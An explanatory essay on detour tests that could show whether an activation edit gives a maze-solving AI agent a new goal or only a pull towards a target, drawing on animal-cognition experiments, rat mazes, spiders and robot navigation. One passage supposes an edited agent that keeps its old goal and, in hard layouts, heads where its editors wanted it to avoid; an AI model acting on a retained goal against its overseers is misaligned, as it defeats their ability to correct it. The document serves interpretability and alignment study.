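# Testing whether an AI agent plans towards an edited target, using detours that first lead away from it

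## Why is reaching an edited target weak evidence of a new goal?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. In many agents a neural network chooses the actions, and researchers can change where such an agent goes by altering numbers inside the network while it runs. If the agent then reaches the destination they intended, it may have a new goal, or it may only have acquired a tendency to move in that direction. A detour test is a way to find out which change they have made. The tester arranges walls so that any route to the new destination first leads away from it, then watches whether the agent arrives. Psychologists did this with animals first. A century ago, Wolfgang Köhler put food behind a fence to see which animals would go round it.

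### Policy networks and edits

A policy network is a neural network that takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action the agent can take. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one that had learned to find cheese in a maze. It takes in a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and outputs five probabilities, for moving up, down, left or right and for doing nothing. The program draws an action according to those probabilities, the agent takes it, and the network receives a new picture.

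The network turns the picture into probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. An activation is a number that the network computes along the way. Activations differ from picture to picture, while the weights, which were set during training, stay the same.

An edit is a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs. It leaves the weights unchanged. The editor overwrites one or more activations at some layer, and the remaining layers use the altered values. The editor has to repeat this at every step the agent takes, and the effect on the network ends when the editor stops.

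A layer about halfway through the maze network has 32,768 activations. When Mini and colleagues set just one of them to +5.5, the agent often headed for the part of the maze that corresponds to that activation's position, although nothing was there. That part of the maze is the edited target, the place an edit is meant to make the agent head for, whether or not it contains anything.

### Attraction and pursuit

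An agent might walk to an empty square after an edit for either of two reasons. The edit may have added only attraction, a tendency to take whichever step brings the target nearer in a straight line. Or it may have produced pursuit, where the agent reaches the target by whatever route the layout allows, including routes that first lead away from it.

Telling them apart takes two notions of distance, both of which Mini and colleagues measured in their mazes. Straight-line distance ignores walls. If the target lies *a* columns and *b* rows from the agent, it is √(*a*² + *b*²). Path distance is the number of steps on the shortest open route. (Their mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest route between any two squares.)

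On an open floor the path distance is *a* + *b*, and any step that reduces *a* or *b* by one shortens both distances. If the target is three columns right and two rows up, an agent under attraction reaches it in five steps, and so does an efficient agent in pursuit. Their tracks can be identical, so repeating such runs would not help separate the two explanations.

Now suppose the target is three squares to the agent's right, with a wall in between, and the only way round is a corridor that runs two squares left, two up, five right and two down. The straight-line distance is still 3, but the path distance is 11. After two steps along the corridor, the agent is 5 squares from the target in a straight line, and after four it is about 5.4 squares away. It doesn't get closer than it was at the start until the seventh step. An agent driven by pure attraction would stay at the starting square,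 because no open step from there brings it closer to the target, while an agent pursuing the target would follow the corridor round.

How strongly an arrival supports pursuit over attraction depends on how likely it was under each explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent in pursuit gets through the corridor nine times in ten, while an agent under attraction gets through one time in twenty, through stray moves. A single success then multiplies the odds in favour of pursuit by eighteen. On the open floor, both agents nearly always arrive, so an arrival barely changes the odds.

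Mazes are an intermediate case. Despite the walls, reaching a target in a maze doesn't always require a detour, because a corridor can turn many times and still bring the agent nearer at every step, as a staircase of right and up moves does. Whether an arrival is evidence against attraction therefore depends on the route, and a success rate averaged over many target squares combines the informative routes with the rest.

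William James drew this contrast in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890, pp. 6–8), while looking for a mark that separates intelligent from mechanical performances. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo moves towards Juliet in just as straight a line when nothing is in the way, but if a wall is built between them, he soon climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, so whether they reach the magnet depends on what lies in the way, whereas with the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can vary without limit.

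James then described a third case, in which air bubbles rising through water lodge under an inverted jar, much as the filings lodge against the card. A frog in the same position swims up, meets the glass, and then explores restlessly until it happens on the way down and round the brim. Its behaviour counts as pursuit because it gets out, but it could have done so without working out the route beforehand. James also reported an experiment by the physiologist Goltz, in which frogs without their cerebral hemispheres often escaped from under a glass bell in the same way.

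Pursuit describes what an agent does, and planning is one possible way of doing it. Planning here means choosing actions by forming possible routes and judging where they lead. This definition follows Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, requires that an agent form plans (sequences of possible future actions), that it evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and that the plans influence what it then does. Bush and colleagues looked for all three inside their agent because some other mechanism might have explained its good play on puzzles that seem to require planning. Similarly, when an agent goes around a wall, that is good evidence against pure attraction but weaker evidence of planning.

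### How plausible is a mere pull?

The maze network has learned to get round walls to reach real cheese, but that skill may not extend to an edited target. There are also signs that trained agents are drawn towards targets as well as following routes to them. The network may therefore simply be drawn towards the edited target, although its training on mazes makes this explanation less plausible.

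Mini and colleagues studied how the unedited maze network behaves at junctions where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the top-right corner, the region where the cheese had always been during training. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped to predict which way the agent would go, even after they allowed for path distance. Once the number of steps is known, straight-line distance has no bearing on the effort of reaching the cheese. Straight-line closeness is therefore one influence on the agent's choices, though a statistical result about junctions doesn't show that the agent is simply drawn straight towards the cheese.

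Language-model agents show something similar. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had a language model move through small grid worlds towards a goal square. One version included a key but removed the door it would have opened. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Some wasted moves would go that way by chance, so the 75% figure is less striking than it looks. Still, the agent could clearly reach its goal and was drawn off course by an object that didn't help it get there.

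Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, found another kind of pull. Their maze agents learned to reach a single goal without external reward. The agents were drawn to regions that the network represented as similar to the goal, even if they were far from it, and avoided regions that it represented as unlike the goal, even if they were close to it. This similarity is not the same as straight-line distance, and an agent pulled this way need not stop at a wall. An edit could plausibly create a similar pull by making the network represent a place as similar to the goal, but that would not guarantee how the agent behaves when the route there is difficult.

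Edits can also change actions without changing the goal. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested trained controllers for simulated robots that are supposed to handle whichever object an instruction names. They replayed identical starting scenes, naming a different object each time. Ten of the controllers followed every version of the instruction in only 3.9% of 1,000 scenes, whereas a chooser that ignored the instruction would manage 16%. A general-purpose AI agent managed 88%, so the requests were not impossible. The controllers' apparent obedience in these scenes was largely a habit that sometimes matched the request. In a smaller case study, Li and colleagues replaced some of a controller's internal representations with those from a run under another instruction. The predicted actions changed, but not necessarily towards the other instruction's goal. This result is limited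 because the robot did not carry out the predicted actions, but it is still a reason not to infer a changed goal from a changed movement.

### What an editor stands to lose

Some people hope to make AI systems safe with this kind of intervention. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposed finding the process inside an AI that searches for ways to reach a target, finding the AI's concept of what people want it to aim at, and making that concept the search's target. If that worked, the system would pursue the new target with all the resourcefulness it had applied to the old one. The proposal assumes that the AI contains such a search process, and Wentworth acknowledged that this assumption could be wrong.

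A* is a standard route-finding algorithm that uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to decide which paths to try first. One commenter under the post objected that retargeting such a search would require changing both the goal and the estimate. A reply pointed out that the estimate is easy to get, since in a maze it can be the straight-line distance, ignoring the walls. An agent that followed this estimate alone, one step at a time, would be under attraction as defined above. So a network might contain the estimate without doing any search, or an edit might change the estimate but leave the search aimed at its old goal.

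These possibilities have very different practical consequences for the editor. Suppose someone edits a delivery robot to go to a new charging point, and it arrives in all fifty trials in an open hall. Then somebody moves a row of shelves into its path. A robot with only a pull towards the charging point ends up facing the shelves until its battery runs out, but that failure is at least easy to see. A worse one is possible if the edit added a pull and left the old goal in place, because the robot can still find its way round obstacles to the old goal. It would follow the pull in easy layouts, but in a hard one, where the pull leads nowhere, it would go to the place its editor wanted it to avoid.

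Edits to language models have a reputation for being unreliable when conditions change. The usual method is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations at some layer to make the model, say, more honest or more inclined to refuse. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) cites earlier findings that the effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer, and can weaken when the inputs shift only moderately. The paper scores an edit by how steeply the model's preference for a wanted answer over an unwanted one rises as the edit gets stronger. This is a sensible way to measure an edit's effect on a single choice, but it does not show, and was not designed to show, whether the model would work towards the same end by an indirect route.

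If an agent will only work in layouts its editors have tested, it hardly matters whether the edit just pushes it towards the target or makes it pursue the target as a goal. The difference matters when someone relies on the edit in untested layouts, which is usually why people change an agent's goal instead of dictating its moves.

Conversely, Arghal and colleagues caution that an agent may consistently fail because it lacks the ability, even if it has the goal. For example, an agent that stalls at a wall on its way to an edited target might stall at the same wall on its way to real cheese.

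## What did Köhler, Tolman and their successors find about detours?

Wolfgang Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) describes experiments he ran at a research station on Tenerife, mostly in the first half of 1914 and mostly with chimpanzees. In each one, he blocked the direct way to some food, left a roundabout way open, and let the animal see the whole situation. He reasoned that an animal with a clear path to food it can see heads straight for it, probably without needing any experience, so only an obstacle would bring out anything more.

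A simple detour around a fence on open ground was too easy for Köhler's chimpanzees. They went round any obstacle if they could see enough of the space around it, even if they had to go through trees or along the underside of a roof. Köhler saw no particular sign in this of insight (roughly, grasping a problem as a whole before acting), so he gave them harder versions. In one, he weighted a basket of fruit with stones, hung it from the wire roof of the playground and set it swinging so that it nearly reached a scaffold at the end of each swing. A chimpanzee named Grande jumped at it from the ground and missed. Another, Chica, looked the situation over quietly, then ran to the scaffold and waited with her arms out until the basket came to her.

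### At the fence

The simple fence was more revealing with other animals. For a dog, Köhler fenced off a square of ground beside a house, with one side of the fence parallel to the wall and a metre away from it. This made a passage two metres long, with a railing closing one end. He led the dog to the railing, kept her busy with food there, and then put more food on the far side. She seemed to hesitate for a moment, then turned right round and ran out of the passage and round the fence to the food in one smooth curve.

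A fifteen-month-old girl, who had learned to walk alone only a few weeks before, did much the same in a similar blind alley. She first pushed against the partition, towards the attractive object behind it. Then she looked slowly round and along the alley, laughed, and trotted round the corner to the object.

Hens did far worse, even with easier layouts. They rushed at the wire and ran from side to side in front of it. Some kept this up for a long time, even though the way round was short and they knew most of it. The hens that got round managed only fairly direct detours. Köhler concluded that hens apparently cannot manage a detour that begins by leading away from the food, as the dog's and the child's had.

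These findings rest on a handful of animals, and Köhler gives no success rates. Later experiments also cast doubt on his verdict on hens. *The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) reviews at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species, and cites experiments in which chicks made impressive detours within a few days of hatching.

### The pull of nearby food

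The most useful observation in Köhler's chapter came when he repeated the dog's test at a wire fence. When he threw the food well beyond the fence, the dog dashed off in a wide bend and got it. When he dropped it just outside the fence, directly in front of her, she stayed where she was, seemingly helpless, and pushed her nose at the wire again and again.

The walk to the nearby food was shorter. Suppose a straight fence is 4 metres long and the dog stands against the middle of it. She has to walk about 7.4 metres to reach food 5 metres beyond the fence, but only about 4.1 metres to reach food half a metre beyond it. As she walks to the end of the fence, her straight-line distance from the far food rises by only 0.4 metres, from 5 to 5.4, while her distance from the near food rises by almost 1.6 metres, from 0.5 to nearly 2.1.

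This increase is the required retreat. On any route that reaches the target, the agent's straight-line distance from it must at some point exceed the starting distance by at least this much. In the corridor example in the previous section, the required retreat was about 2.4 squares. It also depends on the shape of the barrier. In a deep, narrow blind alley, the dog has to back out the whole length wherever the food is, so moving the food closer hardly changes the required retreat in metres. But it does make the retreat larger relative to the starting distance. A dog that starts half a metre from the food and has to back off two metres ends up five times as far from the food as she started.

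The dog had just run round a fence successfully, so ignorance of the route doesn't explain her failure. Köhler thought that the nearness of the food and her concentration on its smell blocked the "idea" of the wide circle. This fits another test with the same dog, in which he threw food out of a window and shut the window at once, so that she could see neither the food nor most of the way to it. She jumped at the pane once, stood a moment and looked at him, then ran out of the door and round the house to the place below the window. This detour was easier for her than walking round a fence with the food just in front of her.

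So the same dog seemed to be pursuing the food when it was far away, but merely drawn towards it when it was close. A tester who had used only the close position would have wrongly concluded that attraction alone explained her behaviour.

Later experiments support the observation. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, chickens, human infants, long-tailed macaques and toads also found detours easier when the goal was farther away. Cats, chickens, dogs, mice and infants all tend to get round an opaque barrier more easily than a see-through one of the same shape, although the results of at least one study contradict this. Researchers usually explain the difficulty as a failure of inhibition, meaning that the animal knows the way round but can't stop itself from reaching straight for the food.

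The cylinder task best isolates the ability to suppress a direct reach. The experimenter puts food in the middle of an opaque tube, lets the animal learn to take it from one of the open ends, and then replaces the tube with a transparent one of the same shape. Getting the food takes the same movement the animal has already learned, so if it now bumps into the front of the tube, it probably could not suppress the direct reach. In a comparison of 36 species, the great apes did best. Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws later scored about as well as the apes, despite having much smaller brains, while parrots did poorly at first but became perfect with repeated testing.

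Brain lesions in marmosets suggest that animals can fail detour tasks for more than one reason. Kabadayi and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex were poor at reaching round a transparent box, but long training with an opaque box cured the problem. Monkeys with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex learned to reach round the opaque box, then had trouble applying the solution to the transparent one. A bump against clear plastic looks the same in both groups, and would look the same in a healthy animal that had never encountered clear plastic and did not know it was solid. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore want animals to have experience with transparent objects before anyone tests their inhibition.

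An edited network could contain a conflict similar to that of an animal pressing its nose against the wire, since straight-line distance already influences the maze network's choices. If such an agent stalls behind a wall right next to its edited target, the target's closeness may have overridden a route that the agent would have followed from farther away.

### Telling a solution from an accident

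An animal that rushes about at a fence for long enough will sometimes end up on the other side. Köhler held that an observer can tell such an accident from a real solution by the form of the movement. In a real solution the animal reaches the food in one continuous run, while an accidental solution is a series of separate movements, each with its own start, direction and speed, that happen to add up to a path. When the problem is new, there is often a visible break in behaviour just before the run. For example, the dog stops and then turns completely round, or the child looks about and her face lights up.

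In some trials, Köhler's hens zigzagged in front of the wire until they happened on a place from which the way round was shorter, then ran the rest without a break. A record that showed only that a hen reached the food would not show that she had covered the first part of the route, which led away from it, by chance.

A smooth run is good evidence that the animal didn't find the detour by chance, but weaker evidence that it has just worked the detour out, because a practised habit would look smooth too. Köhler's dog was an adult and had presumably gone round fences before.

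Practice seriously complicates these results, because most detour studies test each animal many times and many find improvement. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how an animal could first pass by luck. It bumps into the barrier several times, gives up and wanders off. When it reaches the end of the barrier, it sees or smells the food again with nothing in the way and goes straight to it. An animal that is merely drawn to the food can succeed this way if something makes it stop trying for a while. After a few such successes, it may have learned the route. With enough repetition, an animal can even keep using a detour it no longer needs. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour about 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when he later opened one.

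Some experimenters therefore count only the first trial. Others add wrong turns, so that an animal can't succeed just by wandering off. In one design, a chick sees its goal through a barrier, has to turn away from the goal, and then chooses among four compartments, two of which lead to it. A chick choosing at random would still succeed half the time, and robots with no stored map of the goal's position have matched the chicks.

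An experiment with pet dogs shows how hard it is to say what makes a particular detour difficult. Pongrácz, Miklósi and colleagues (2001), in *Social learning in dogs*, set up a V-shaped wire-mesh fence, 1 metre high with sides 3 metres long. Fifteen dogs started outside the point of the V with a toy or food just inside it, so they had to go round one end and in. Another fifteen started inside the V with the target just outside the point, so they had to go out and round. Each dog had six trials of up to a minute, then a seventh with the positions reversed.

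Most dogs in both groups reached the target on the first attempt, so counting arrivals would have shown little difference between them. The dogs that had to get out were clearly faster than those that had to get in, and they improved after their first trial. The dogs that had to get in did not improve significantly over six trials. They also did not keep to the side of the fence that had first worked, which led Pongrácz and colleagues to suggest that some had got behind the fence by chance. Practice in one direction did not help with the other. After six outward detours, dogs were slower at the inward one than they had been on their first outward trial.

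Pongrácz and colleagues suggest that dogs may have more practice at getting out of places than into them, and that from inside the V either way out will do. They also suggest that the inward detour begins with a long walk away from the target, whereas the outward one runs mostly sideways to it. The dimensions in their paper make this last explanation doubtful. The target lay close to the point of the V, and the ends of the fence were 3 metres from that point. A dog outside started 2 metres from the point and so had to get about 1 metre farther from the target. A dog inside started half a metre from the point and had to get about 2.5 metres farther away. The dogs thus did better where the required retreat was larger. Even if a dog first ran up to the wire, it had to back off the same 3 metres on either side, so required retreat alone does not predict which detour dogs will find harder. Kabadayi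 and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation, that dogs avoid going into narrow spaces.

In a second experiment, the dogs watched a person walk round the fence to put the target down. Within two or three trials they were markedly faster on the inward detour, though they did not copy the person's exact path. So success at a fence can also come from being shown the way.

### Rats and the blocked path

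In 1930 Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, and C. H. Honzik published *"Insight" in Rats*, which reported the best-known detour experiment of the period. Their maze had three paths from the start to the food. Path 1 was the shortest and Path 3 the longest. Paths 1 and 2 shared their last stretch, while Path 3 reached the food separately.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, repeated the experiment with simulated rats. On the first day, each rat had to run all three paths once and could then choose freely for nine runs, and this established a preference for Path 1. On each of the next thirteen days, ten of the twelve runs had a block on Path 1 before the place where Path 2 joined it. The rat ran up to the block, turned back to the first junction, and chose between Path 2 and Path 3. Path 2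 was still open and shorter than Path 3, so the rats came to prefer it. The other two runs each day had no block, to maintain the preference for Path 1.

On the fifteenth day the experimenters moved the block to the stretch that Paths 1 and 2 shared, so only Path 3 was open. For thirteen days, Path 2 had been the best choice when Path 1 was blocked. A rat that ran into the block and turned back would now be wrong to follow its habit of taking Path 2, which led to the same block.

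According to the summary in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006), the real rats went directly to Path 3. The simulated rats, which chose routes by searching a learned map of the maze, picked Path 3 significantly more often than Path 2, and Martinet and colleagues take this to match the original finding. Their result is an average over seven runs with the block in its new place. The first run matters most, because a rat that finds Path 2 closed can learn from that.

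This experiment used a maze rather than a fence, and the rats had already run all three paths. Singer and colleagues point out that it never tested whether they could choose a new one. Köhler had objected to mazes in general because an animal inside one cannot see the whole layout, so its first way out is necessarily a matter of chance, and the experimenter then studies how it uses experience. The retreat also differed, because the rat was running back along a dead end to the choice point and had nowhere else to go. It had practised turning back about 130 times. Turning back therefore showed nothing about planning, and the only evidence was which path the rat took next.

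That choice is still informative, because a strong habit competes with the only route that works. A rat that ranked the paths by length or past success would have taken Path 2. If a rat avoided Path 2, the position of the block must have affected its choice. The rat may have understood that Path 2 also ran through the blocked stretch, but there are simpler explanations. For instance, it passed the place where Path 2 joined on its way to the new block, and may have associated that place with the failure that followed.

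Tolman and Honzik wrote that insight was "definitely proved", but others at the time disagreed, as Dewsbury recounts in *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (2000). Tolman's student Hsiao had already reported evidence of insight in a similar experiment in 1929. But Gilhousen in 1931, Keller and Hill in 1936 and Kuo in 1937 questioned whether insight was needed to explain such results. Harsh also took up the subject in *Disturbance and "Insight" in Rats* (1937). Kuo, who had also been Tolman's student, named the rival explanation in the title of his paper, *Forced Movement or Insight?* He called words such as "insight" and "reasoning" "lazy substitutes for a more careful laboratory analysis".

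Dewsbury repeats Bertrand Russell's joke that American rats rush about frantically until they hit on the answer by chance, while German rats produce it from their inner consciousness. On the American side, Thorndike had put cats and dogs in boxes that opened when the animal worked a mechanism, and he saw only trial and error. Köhler replied that the animals often couldn't see how the mechanism worked, so they had no chance to show anything else.

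### Why a shortcut is a different test

Tolman's sunburst maze of 1946 tests nearly the opposite of what his three-path maze tests, though people often mention the two together. In it, 56 rats learned an indirect path from a round table to food. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish then blocked that path near its start and opened a fan of 18 new ones, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 (36%) took this path, and the next most popular one drew 9. Tolman argued that the rats had a map of the space in their heads.

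A rat simply drawn towards the remembered place would have made the same choice, because the correct path pointed at it. A rat could also have headed for the lamp behind the food, which was the only light in the room. A rat doing either would pass the sunburst maze but get stuck in a detour test. The maze can show that an animal remembers where the food was, but not whether it plans a route there or is only drawn in that direction.

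The finding has not held up well either. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments from 13 published studies of rats, monkeys and people, and found above-chance use of the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. In 32%, the subjects favoured paths next to the one they had learned in training, and in 26% they had no preference. In the few apparent successes with human subjects, people were steering by a visible cue. Unusual features of the original study may have made rats appear more likely to choose the shortcut. Tolman's team did not count choices of the six leftmost paths, which led away from the food. If a rat ran down one of these, they counted its next choice instead. Even so, Duvelle and Grieves find that neither this nor any other known difference fully explains why Tolman's rats did so well.

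### Spiders that walk away from their prey

Some of the clearest detours on record come from jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which eat other spiders and see unusually well. *Extended spider cognition* describes how a wild *Portia* watches a motionless spider in its web from a distance, then takes a roundabout path, often losing sight of the prey on the way. It arrives near the top of the web and lowers itself on a thread until it can grab the prey.

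*Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes a laboratory version. The spider starts on top of a tower, where it can see two boxes and a raised walkway leading to each. One box contains lures made from dead prey spiders, and the other contains bits of leaf of about the same size. The boxes are too far away to reach by jumping, and the whole apparatus stands in water, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the lures, the spider has to climb down, walk directly away from them to the pole where the correct walkway begins, and follow it back. Once the spider has left the tower, the experimenters remove the lures and the leaves.

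Of the spiders tested, 251 took the correct walkway and 15 the wrong one. Each had a single trial and had never seen the apparatus before, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error. The experimenters chose the box with the lures at random, so a fixed preference for one side would not have reliably led the spiders to the correct walkway. They could not have been heading for visible prey, because the prey was no longer visible, and heading straight for its remembered place would have taken them away from the start of the correct walkway. The result is not limited to one genus. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports a similar two-path experiment with fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spiders, all of which chose the correct route significantly more often than chance.

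In the usual test with a see-through barrier, as Cross and colleagues describe it, a dog or a cat goes round only after repeatedly failing to reach the food directly. The spiders, by contrast, did not repeatedly try to leap at the lures. Part of the difference is probably due to the layout, since vertebrates find detours easier when the goal is distant and drops out of sight. The comparison therefore does not establish that spiders reason better than dogs.

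Researchers also disagree about what the spiders do on top of the tower. Cross and colleagues believe the spiders plan the detour before setting out, using an innate but flexible ability. Kabadayi and colleagues note that other researchers explain the same behaviour as a series of smaller steps, in which the spider scans its surroundings and responds to what it sees at each point, without ever having the whole route in mind.

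## What can get an agent round a barrier besides planning?

However *Portia* gets round barriers, an artificial agent can do it with simple responses. Engineers have built robots that get round barriers without planning a route. A small grid shows why attraction to the target is not enough by itself.

### A fence and a pocket

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. It starts at (0, 0) and its target is at (4, 0). A fence fills the column *x* = 1 from *y* = −2 to *y* = 2. A shortest route goes up three squares, right four and down three, for a total of ten steps, and the route below the fence is equally long. The first three steps increase the agent's straight-line distance from the target from 4 to 5.

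An agent under attraction stays at the start, as in the earlier corridor example, because the fence blocks the step to the right and any other step would take it farther from the target.

If the fence also has two arms, along *y* = 2 and *y* = −2, each running from *x* = −2 to *x* = 0, the agent is at the closed end of a pocket that opens only on the side away from the target. The shortest route now takes 16 steps. The first six, three left and three up, lead away from the target, and the rest go seven right and three down.

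| Square on the route | Steps taken | Straight-line distance to target | Path distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 5.0 | 15 |
| (−3, 0) | 3 | 7.0 | 13 |
| (−3, 3) | 6 | 7.6 | 10 |
| (2, 3) | 11 | 3.6 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | 13 | 3.0 | 3 |
| (4, 0) | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Every route to the target has a point where the agent is farthest from the target in a straight line. The required retreat is that distance on the route where it is smallest, minus the starting distance. It is 5 − 4 = 1.0 for the fence and about 7.6 − 4 = 3.6 for the pocket, although the agent and the target start in the same places in both. Pure attraction fails whenever the required retreat is above zero, because an agent that only moves nearer to the target can never be farther away than it was at the start.

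### Robots steered by imaginary forces

Robot engineers ran into the same trap in the 1980s. In *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, Khatib (1986) steered robots with imaginary forces. The target attracts the robot, each obstacle repels it at close range, and the robot follows the sum of these forces. Engineers call this an artificial potential field and picture it as a landscape where the robot moves downhill, with the target at the lowest point and the obstacles as hills.

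But the landscape can have other hollows, called local minima, where the forces cancel out. Khatib warned that a robot could come to rest in one before it reached its goal. He didn't intend the method to solve planning problems, and suggested that a higher level of control should set intermediate goals and let the forces bring the robot to each in turn. In the pocket, a robot attracted first to (−3, 0), then to (−3, 3), then to (4, 3) and finally to the target would meet no wall, but whatever chose those points would have done the planning.

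Changing the strength of the attraction doesn't get the robot round the barrier. *FACA* (2025), a paper on keeping groups of robots from colliding, gives the standard formula for the attractive potential, ½*ηd*², where *d* is the straight-line distance to the goal and *η* sets the strength. A larger *η* pulls the robot harder in the same direction, so it still ends up in front of the same fence.

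Repulsion from a barrier can help an agent get round it. A robot that heads for a target behind a round post will usually slide off to one side, because the post pushes it outwards as well as back. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, worked out when this is reliable for obstacles with no hollows. The landscape has a single low point, as close to the target as the designer likes, if the obstacles are not too flat and the attraction rises at a similar rate in all directions, or if the target is not close to an obstacle's edge. The difficult case is therefore a broad, flat barrier with the target just behind it, which is where Köhler's dog got stuck. A small post would be a poor test of planning, since an agent could get past it by attraction and repulsion alone. The pocket is a better test of this mechanism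 because its walls push the agent back from three sides, and the guarantee does not cover hollow obstacles.

In *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, Koren and Borenstein (1991) drew on their experience with the mobile robot CARMEL to describe U-shaped obstacles as a typical trap and consider two remedies. They gave up the first, a set of recovery rules, because such rules tend to produce inefficient paths. The second was a program that detected when the robot was trapped and then ran a route planner. They also found that the two sides of a doorway can together push a robot straight back from the opening. An agent steered by potential fields could therefore fail at a narrow gap even if going through it required no retreat, and a tester might mistake that for a failure to make a detour.

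### Random wandering

The maze network draws each action at random from its probabilities, so an agent can still make stray moves under a strong pull. Suppose an agent under attraction moves at random on one step in ten, with all four directions equally likely, and otherwise steps nearer to the target if it can. To pass the plain fence, it has to make about three stray moves in the right directions before the pull brings it back. This happens about once in 30,000 steps, so the agent would pass in fewer than one in a hundred trials of 200 steps. Leaving the pocket takes six such moves, which happens about once in several hundred million steps.

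Each extra square of depth makes an escape about thirty times rarer still, so a deeper pocket soon exposes an agent of this kind.

An agent that moves entirely at random gets out much sooner, because nothing pulls it back. In any enclosed layout, it will eventually visit every square it can reach, so with enough time it passes every detour test, much as James's frog finds its way out from under the jar. A tester can detect this agent too by using a deeper pocket in a larger space and setting a time limit, because random movement takes much longer than the shortest route. Engineers sometimes use randomness deliberately, and *AI based Algorithms of Path Planning, Navigation and Control* (2021) lists "random motion" among the techniques for escaping local minima.

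### Following the wall

A more efficient method is to follow the wall. In the 1980s Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov studied simple rules for doing this, now known as bug algorithms, and proved that they bring a robot on a flat surface to any target it can reach. Under one of these rules, the robot heads straight for the target until it hits an obstacle, then turns to a fixed side, such as the left, and follows the obstacle's edge. It leaves the edge when it gets back to the straight line between its starting point and the target, at a point nearer the target than where it hit the obstacle. It then heads for the target again. The robot has no map and never compares routes.

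In the pocket, this robot turns left at the fence and follows the inside of the upper arm to the opening. It then goes round the end of the arm, along the top and down behind the fence to the line *y* = 0, and walks the last two squares to the target. This takes 16 steps, and getting round the plain fence takes ten. Both are the minimum possible, so counting steps would not distinguish this robot from a perfect planner in either layout.

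An uneven fence would help distinguish an agent that compares routes from a robot that always turns left. If the plain fence runs up to *y* = 8 but still ends at *y* = −2 below, the route over the top takes 22 steps and the route underneath takes ten. The robot that always turns left takes the long way in this layout and the short way in its mirror image, so the tester needs to run both. An agent that compares routes should take the short way each time.

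Another method is to start the agent outside the pocket, at (−4, 0). The wall-follower walks in, hits the fence and comes out, taking 20 steps when 14 would be enough. An agent under attraction walks in and stays there, even though the required retreat from this square is zero. It starts 8 squares from the target and could have moved to 7 squares away, then gone round the corner of an arm without ever being more than 7.6 away. So attraction, which always fails when the required retreat is above zero, can also fail when it is zero. Walking into the pocket doesn't prove that an agent can't plan, since Koren and Borenstein's system called its planner only after it had detected a trap.

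Robots that follow walls out of traps are common. *Escaping Local Minima* (2024) combines a potential field with a wall-follower, and *Behavior-based Navigation of Mobile Robot in Unknown Environments Using Fuzzy Logic* (2017) uses seven fixed control rules to get a robot out of a U-shaped trap. The rules apply when the target is behind the robot, the distance to it is growing, and there is an obstacle to one side. The robot then goes straight on until it has cleared the obstacle, instead of turning back towards the target as it otherwise would.

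The bug rule needs some memory. Halfway out of the pocket, the robot has to keep a record that it is following a wall and of how far it was from the target when it hit that wall. The maze network chooses each action from the current picture alone, so it could not carry out the rule literally. It might still do something equivalent, because the picture shows all the walls at once.

### A habit of turning back

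An agent trained in mazes has met many dead ends and could have learned to turn back from them or avoid them without working out where any corridor leads. The American psychologist Clark Hull set out in detail how a rat might learn this. He had developed some of his ideas in the 1920s while analysing Köhler's experiments with apes, because he wanted to explain the apes' behaviour without appealing to insight.

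Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, first deduced that rats should prefer blind alleys that point towards the food. Once a rat has learned roughly where the food is, such an alley would be the start of a short path to it if the far end were open. More training should therefore make the rat's score worse for a while.

He then explained how the rat unlearns the preference. Each time the end wall stops the rat, its tendency to go forward weakens, most at the wall and less further back. In his example, this tendency starts at about 32 units at the end of the alley, while the tendency to turn round and leave stays at 14. When the forward tendency drops below 14, the rat turns. Turning early also frustrates the rat, which weakens the forward tendency a little further back, so it turns even earlier next time. Eventually it runs past the alley's entrance.

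Hull's theory implies that in the last of these trials the rat is still drawn towards the food and has merely learned to hold back, although anyone who saw only that trial would probably think the rat had understood that the alley was closed. Hull predicted that the faint sound of a buzzer on the way to the alley could undo this inhibition, so that the rat would go in again.

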